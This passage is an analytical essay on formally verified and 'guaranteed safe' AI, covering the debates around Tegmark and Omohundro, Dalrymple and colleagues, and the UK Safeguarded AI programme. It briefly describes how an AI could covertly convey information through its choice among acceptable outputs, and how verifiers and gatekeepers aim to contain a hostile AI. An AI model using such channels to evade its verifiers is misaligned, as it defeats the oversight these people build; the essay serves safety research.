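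The forecast about interpretability has fared worst. Tegmark and Omohundro called the field's progress remarkable and hoped that its tools would turn networks into verified code. Researchers still cannot fully explain how a large language model computes its answers. In all the studies of verified code above, models wrote programs to meet a specification rather than extracting them from a trained network. Partial findings about a network can help people monitor it but do not provide a program to replace it.

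### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In 2024, Andrew Dickson published five objections to formal verification as a defence against major AI threats, and Omohundro responded in the discussion that followed.

Dickson began by arguing that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would not fail because of bugs in its own code, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk in Mars missions. Omohundro replied that bridge builders rely on models too, that their bridges last because they know where those models are valid, and that a proof could certify that a design follows their rules. Another participant objected that a designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could follow the rules and still succeed. Omohundro agreed that today's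 engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, which is a large concession because the proposal is meant to protect against them.

Dickson next argued that the worst threats are too complex to model. To prove a virus harmless, he thought, one would have to simulate its effects on some 36 trillion human cells over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell. Omohundro proposed a simpler check for synthesis machines, which would make only sequences that carry a cryptographic signature from a regulator or research committee. A machine can reliably check a signature, but the regulator or committee would have to judge which sequences are harmful, and no proof covers that judgment.

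Dickson's third objection was that even a good model needs data about the starting conditions. In 2024, Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Omohundro pointed out elsewhere in the discussion that proofs need not simulate anything. For example, conservation of energy limits how far a weight on an ideal spring can swing, and we can find that limit without calculating the weight's path. But the limit depends on the starting energy, which someone has to measure, and nobody knows a comparably simple law for human brains.

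Dickson also expected AI's help to come too late. He accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs, but saw little sign that it would soon solve modelling and specification problems. Omohundro called this "our biggest challenge" and wanted detailed plans to be ready before the tools arrived. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. They were right, but this does not settle the dispute, because Dickson had already accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs.

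Finally, Dickson asked how anyone would know that the machine they were using matched the one described in the proof. A chip may have a defect or a backdoor, and the user of an online chatbot cannot inspect its hardware. He concluded that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspection. In response, Omohundro proposed using secure devices to keep trustworthy records of how each component was made and maintained. The same question applies to those devices, so people would still have to inspect some of them by other means.

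In these replies Omohundro described a narrower goal than that of the 2023 paper, which aimed for AGI that provably never lies or invents bioweapons. He mainly wanted to protect software, hardware and other infrastructure against attacks by AI. This goal is easier to defend, and the rebuilt HACMS quadcopter is a small precedent for it. Another participant explained that proving a program cannot harm any other system is harder than proving it resists attack. Engineers would have to model all the other systems, including their undiscovered bugs, rather than just the program and its possible inputs.

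### What the impossibility results prove

Two papers go further than Dickson and argue that some guarantees are mathematically impossible. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. They call a system safe if it never gives a false answer, although it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

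In its simplest form, the proof uses a program that queries the system on whether the program itself always stops. If the system outputs yes, the program runs forever; otherwise, it stops at once. A yes would therefore be false, so a safe system never outputs it, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts the system can prove this by the same reasoning, but the system itself can never output that answer.

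The theorem does little to undermine the 2023 proposal. By this definition, a single self-referential program is enough to disqualify a system as an AGI, even if it outperforms people at everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also define safety as truthful answers, while Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to prevent harmful actions. A checker that sometimes declines suits proof-carrying code, because the hardware does not run code without a proof.

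Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, starts from Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. An exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed, finite machine, but it may take impossibly long. Gumbau Mezquita extends the result to systems that rewrite their own code. For a broad class of rewriting procedures, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

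These theorems, like the undecidability result that Seshia and colleagues cited, still allow proofs about particular programs, and an engineer can design a program to make its proof easier. Omohundro gave this reply in 2024 to critics who cited the halting problem, the impossibility of deciding for every program whether it stops. A system can likewise reject any rewrite that comes without a proof. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a system that demands proofs will also block safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This is a real drawback, but it does not make certification impossible.

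The conclusion about lasting certificates is also too strong. Suppose a delivery robot rewrites its route planner every night, but all its commands pass through a verified filter that the planner cannot change and that limits the robot's speed to 6 km/h. The robot's behaviour may never stop changing, but one proof about the filter covers every future planner, as long as the hardware works. Sastry's 2011 controller kept its learned model out of the safety argument in a similar way. Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a loss of generality, so the conclusion depends heavily on what "general" means. In practice, the filter works only for properties that a simple program can check. It can compare a speed with 6 km/h, but nobody has written a comparable test for whether a message will deceive its reader.

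## The guaranteed safe AI framework of 2024 and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires three components. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the AI against the specification in the world model. The result is a quantitative guarantee, which may be a proof that the AI never violates the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does. The world model makes it possible to check the consequences of the AI's outputs. For example, a filter that limits a robot's speed needs only the robot's commands, but one that checks whether the robot will hurt anyone also needs a model of the world in which the robot acts.

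Under the definition, the specification should also encode the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and over-approximate those effects where feasible.

Formally, a guaranteed safe system has four parts, ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩. The policy π is the AI's rule for choosing an action based on all its past observations and actions. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification ψ (psi) gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a collision. The verifier V computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the result lies in a permitted range.

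The world model returns a set of probability distributions because engineers often don't know the exact probabilities. If they know that a pedestrian steps into the road in 2% of cases, one distribution is enough. If they know only that the figure is between 1% and 5%, the model can include every distribution in that range, and the guarantee has to hold for the worst of them. The 2014 model of distracted drivers that Sastry worked on used ranges of probabilities in a similar way.

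### Three scales of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues ranked the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. World models run from level 0 to level 5. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, though machine learning may have helped to write it. A level 4 model has been proved to be a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

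"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" puts hand-built models at level 4 or 5 and cites the 2020 work of Fremont and colleagues on aircraft and self-driving cars as examples of the approach. That rating seems too generous, because the track tests had shown that the driving simulator could be badly wrong about how close the car would come to a pedestrian, and nobody had proved that the simulator was a sound abstraction.

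Specifications run from level 0 to level 7. A rule that a car must keep a minimum distance from other objects is at level 3, which covers hand-written specifications of limited properties. At level 4, engineers write the specification in logic but use a neural network to determine what counts as a pedestrian, for example. This avoids having to define "pedestrian" in mathematical terms, but the proof then depends on a network that nobody has verified. A level 7 specification would encode everything that humans might want in every context.

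Verifiers have the longest scale, from 0 to 10. Level 1 is ad hoc testing. At level 4, an automated tool uses the system's responses to choose harder tests. A level 6 verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and a level 8 verifier can also measure how much it has left uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to check.

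Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but their definition also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. A regulator who must approve a system this month would learn little from a search that will eventually cover every case.

Much of the Berkeley group's practical work falls below level 8. Seshia and colleagues counted falsification, the guided search for violations, as a formal method. The group's VerifAI tool uses the scores of past simulations to choose new ones, which fits Dalrymple and colleagues' description of level 4, although they did not place the tool on their scale. The later ScenicProver tool comes closer to the standard because it produced a numerical bound, but only for a simulator.

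### The debt to the Berkeley agenda

The idea for a joint paper came from the Bletchley summit on AI safety in 2023, where Dalrymple, Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell realised how similar their agendas were. The paper lists seven agendas as central examples of guaranteed safe AI, including Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal and the 2022 version of verified AI. Dalrymple and Joar Skalse led the drafting, and Seshia was one of six other core authors. Sastry and Sadigh were not authors, so the paper is not evidence of what either thinks of the wider programme.

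The world model and the specification correspond to E and Φ in the 2016 Berkeley scheme. Dalrymple and colleagues did not claim that the three-part structure was new, and traced it to a problem-solving program from 1961. They credited Seshia and colleagues with the idea of system-level specifications, and also took abstraction, compositional proof and run-time protection from the 2022 agenda.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" illustrates the framework with a self-driving car. The specification is a "rulebook", a set of prioritized rules. One rule might limit the probability of a collision, while another might state in temporal logic what the car must always do. The world model is a set of driving scenarios covering the car's other components, the weather and nearby people. Engineers could write it in Berkeley's Scenic language. As in the Berkeley agenda, run-time monitors can switch control to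 a backup system. In this example, the backup follows a smaller set of core rules and relies on fewer assumptions about the road.

A rulebook can include rules besides a minimum distance, such as a ban on driving in closed lanes. But the example leaves out the verifier and the acceptable probability of failure, so it describes only some parts of a guarantee.

### How errors in the world model add up

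A proof covers the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues gave a simple way to allow for this. Suppose a proof shows that a system meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε (epsilon) at each step. The model is then right at any one step with probability at least 1 − ε. The probability that it is right at all n steps, and so that the real system meets the specification, is at least

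(1 − ε)^n.

This multiplication is valid if the risk of a model error at each step is at most ε, given that the model was right at every earlier step. The true probability of safety may be higher, because a model error need not lead to a violation.

If ε is one in a million, the bound is about 0.90 after 100,000 steps and 0.37 after a million. A car whose controller takes ten steps a second would reach 100,000 steps in less than three hours and a million in about 28 hours. The bound would stay above 0.99 for about 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes.

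The accumulation of risk is a reason to prefer short deployments. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested running a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period is also easier to verify. But verifying the system again does not by itself remove the accumulated risk. A hundred deployments of 10,000 steps each add up to a million steps, so if ε stays the same, the bound for the whole series is still 0.37. The breaks help if engineers use them to compare the model with new observations and correct it, which lowers ε.

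Someone also has to estimate ε. If the steps were independent, about three million without an error would show with 95% confidence that ε is below one in a million. A car could record that many in 83 hours, but the bound would apply only to similar conditions. It would be even less reliable against an attacker who seeks out situations where the model is wrong.

### The objection that the problem has only moved

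Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he objected that the framework moves the safety problem around without solving it. Its supporters would still have to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

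Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection and gave three answers. One was that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. This works for uncertainty that engineers know about, but not for variables that nobody thought to include.

They also argued that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. However, an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier must cover every plan the AI might choose. The AI's knowledge may also be spread across billions of parameters in a form that no human can audit.

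The most general answer in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" is that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing assumptions down, because regulators and outside experts can then challenge them. But writing assumptions down doesn't make them true, and some methods require fewer assumptions than others. Judging Waymo's safety from its crash statistics, for example, requires assuming only that future driving will resemble past driving.

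Nora Ammann, another co-author of the framework, replied to Hatfield-Dodds, Dickson and other critics on 31 January 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Hatfield-Dodds had called the parameters of large neural networks "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann largely agreed, but she answered that the verifier does not need to analyse the network because it checks the network's outputs before they affect the world.

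Ammann's answer on world models was over-approximation, which does not require exact predictions. In her virus example, a verifier would check every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any could let the virus in. If none could, the virus would not infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann acknowledged that a full defence built on it is beyond current capabilities. The test is still a much smaller task than the whole-body simulation Dickson had in mind, though it covers only infection and not, for example, toxins.

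She also described a way to stop an AI from hiding messages or harmful effects in its answers. If a thousand schedules for a power grid all meet the specification, the AI can convey about ten bits of information by choosing among them. If the verifier also requires a proof that the answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have exactly one acceptable answer, so Ammann suggested limiting how much information the choice can convey where requiring a unique answer is impractical.

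Ammann thought the approach was best suited to fields with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She did not think it promising for making chatbots safe or for problems that depend on what individual people do.

One commenter on the reply, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, complained that supporters point to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the framework is feasible, but to the need for guarantees on current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. The complaint is fair where a single argument does both. A verified power grid would be worth having because it would limit the damage a hostile AI could do, but it would not guarantee that the AI itself is safe.

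### Models of people and definitions of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, since such a model would amount to an AGI. Instead, they proposed to represent each person by a set of possible behaviours and require the specification to hold for every behaviour in the set.

This can work for physical movement over short periods. A model might let a pedestrian run in any direction at up to 10 m/s. After half a second, the pedestrian is within 5 m of the starting point, and the car can plan around that circle. After five seconds, the circle has a radius of 50 m, and a car on a busy street has nowhere left to go. Driggs-Campbell, Sastry and colleagues described this conflict between accurate and precise models in 2017. Shorter planning periods reduce the conflict but don't remove it. Nobody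 has a limit comparable to a maximum running speed for the effect of a conversation on someone's beliefs.

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a definition of harm based on causal models, which state how each variable depends on others and what would change if someone intervened. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model sets a default utility that represents what would be normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

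Suppose a medical AI does not recommend an experimental drug and the patient dies (utility 0), but would have survived with the drug (utility 0.7). The AI caused harm if the default is that patients receive the drug, but not if the default is that patients with this disease die, because the outcome is then no worse than the default. The facts and the causal model are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on the choice of default, which a proof cannot supply. Dalrymple and colleagues called the definition of harm a starting point and wrote that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

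Both problems are manageable when engineers can replace "harm" with a physical limit that people accept, such as a distance or a voltage. For an AI that gives advice or negotiates, the framework describes the form of a guarantee, but nobody yet has the world model or the specification that such a guarantee requires.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The framework's best-funded test is Safeguarded AI, a British research programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, backed it with £59 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA*. Dalrymple was the programme's first director.

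Dalrymple's original thesis of early 2024 centred on a "gatekeeper". A powerful AI would propose an action, such as a plan for balancing a power grid, and the gatekeeper would allow the action only with a guarantee that it met the specification. He wanted to show that this could be useful in business and in safety-critical work, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, after a first phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months on detailed proposals.

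Dalrymple cancelled that competition shortly before applications closed. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. The programme would instead build a broader set of open-source tools for AI systems to use. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections over the open internet in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He cited HACMS as evidence that verified software can resist attack. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

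By May 2026 Ammann had taken over as director and published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She confirmed that the £18 million had gone to the tools and gave a second reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity.

Neither reason shows that gatekeepers cannot work. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning project before anyone had built the system it was meant to produce, so nobody fully tested the original plan. The rapid progress that prompted the change does not show that the plan was feasible either. Better models make it easier to write code and find proofs, but Hatfield-Dodds's objection was about whether the world model matches reality. The second reason is a judgment about politics, but it matters a good deal to the original purpose, because a gatekeeper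 does not protect anyone from a developer who does not use one.

Ammann chose cybersecurity for its urgency and its unusual potential, and Dalrymple had pointed out that feedback comes faster in information technology. The world model can also be fairly simple in cybersecurity, because it consists largely of a program's possible inputs and an attacker's abilities. Tegmark has moved in a similar direction, and *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) describes his team's work on a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

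The programme keeps its wider aims, and Ammann still wants to verify physical systems that contain neural networks, such as a power grid that a network helps to control. Proving directly that the grid stays stable may be infeasible, so the tools are meant to support neural certificates. These extend an old technique from control theory, the Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of a system a number that behaves like energy. If the number falls at every step until the system reaches its resting state, the system is stable, as when a ball with friction settles at the bottom of a bowl. Finding such a function by hand is impractical for a complicated system, but a neural network can learn a candidate, and a small trusted checker can then test whether it has the required property.

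For specifications, she suggested a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This makes inaction the default, which is not always a good choice. If a grid controller does nothing, the grid may black out, so a controller could be quite dangerous and still meet the specification.

For the programme's cybersecurity work, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page sets out a call for "blue teams" to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, using AI to write proofs that would otherwise take too much labour. Each team receives £2.5 million to £3.5 million and works in eight-week cycles. Deadlines for proposals included 1 July and 31 October 2026, so the teams have had little time to produce results, and the programme ends in late 2027.

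Each team must state which attacks its proof covers and what the proof assumes, and a separate red team will then attack the finished system. If the proof is correct and the red team still breaks in, the attackers must have used something that the specification or the assumptions left out. Ammann wrote in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". The attacks will therefore test the specification and the assumptions, which faster proof-writing does not improve.
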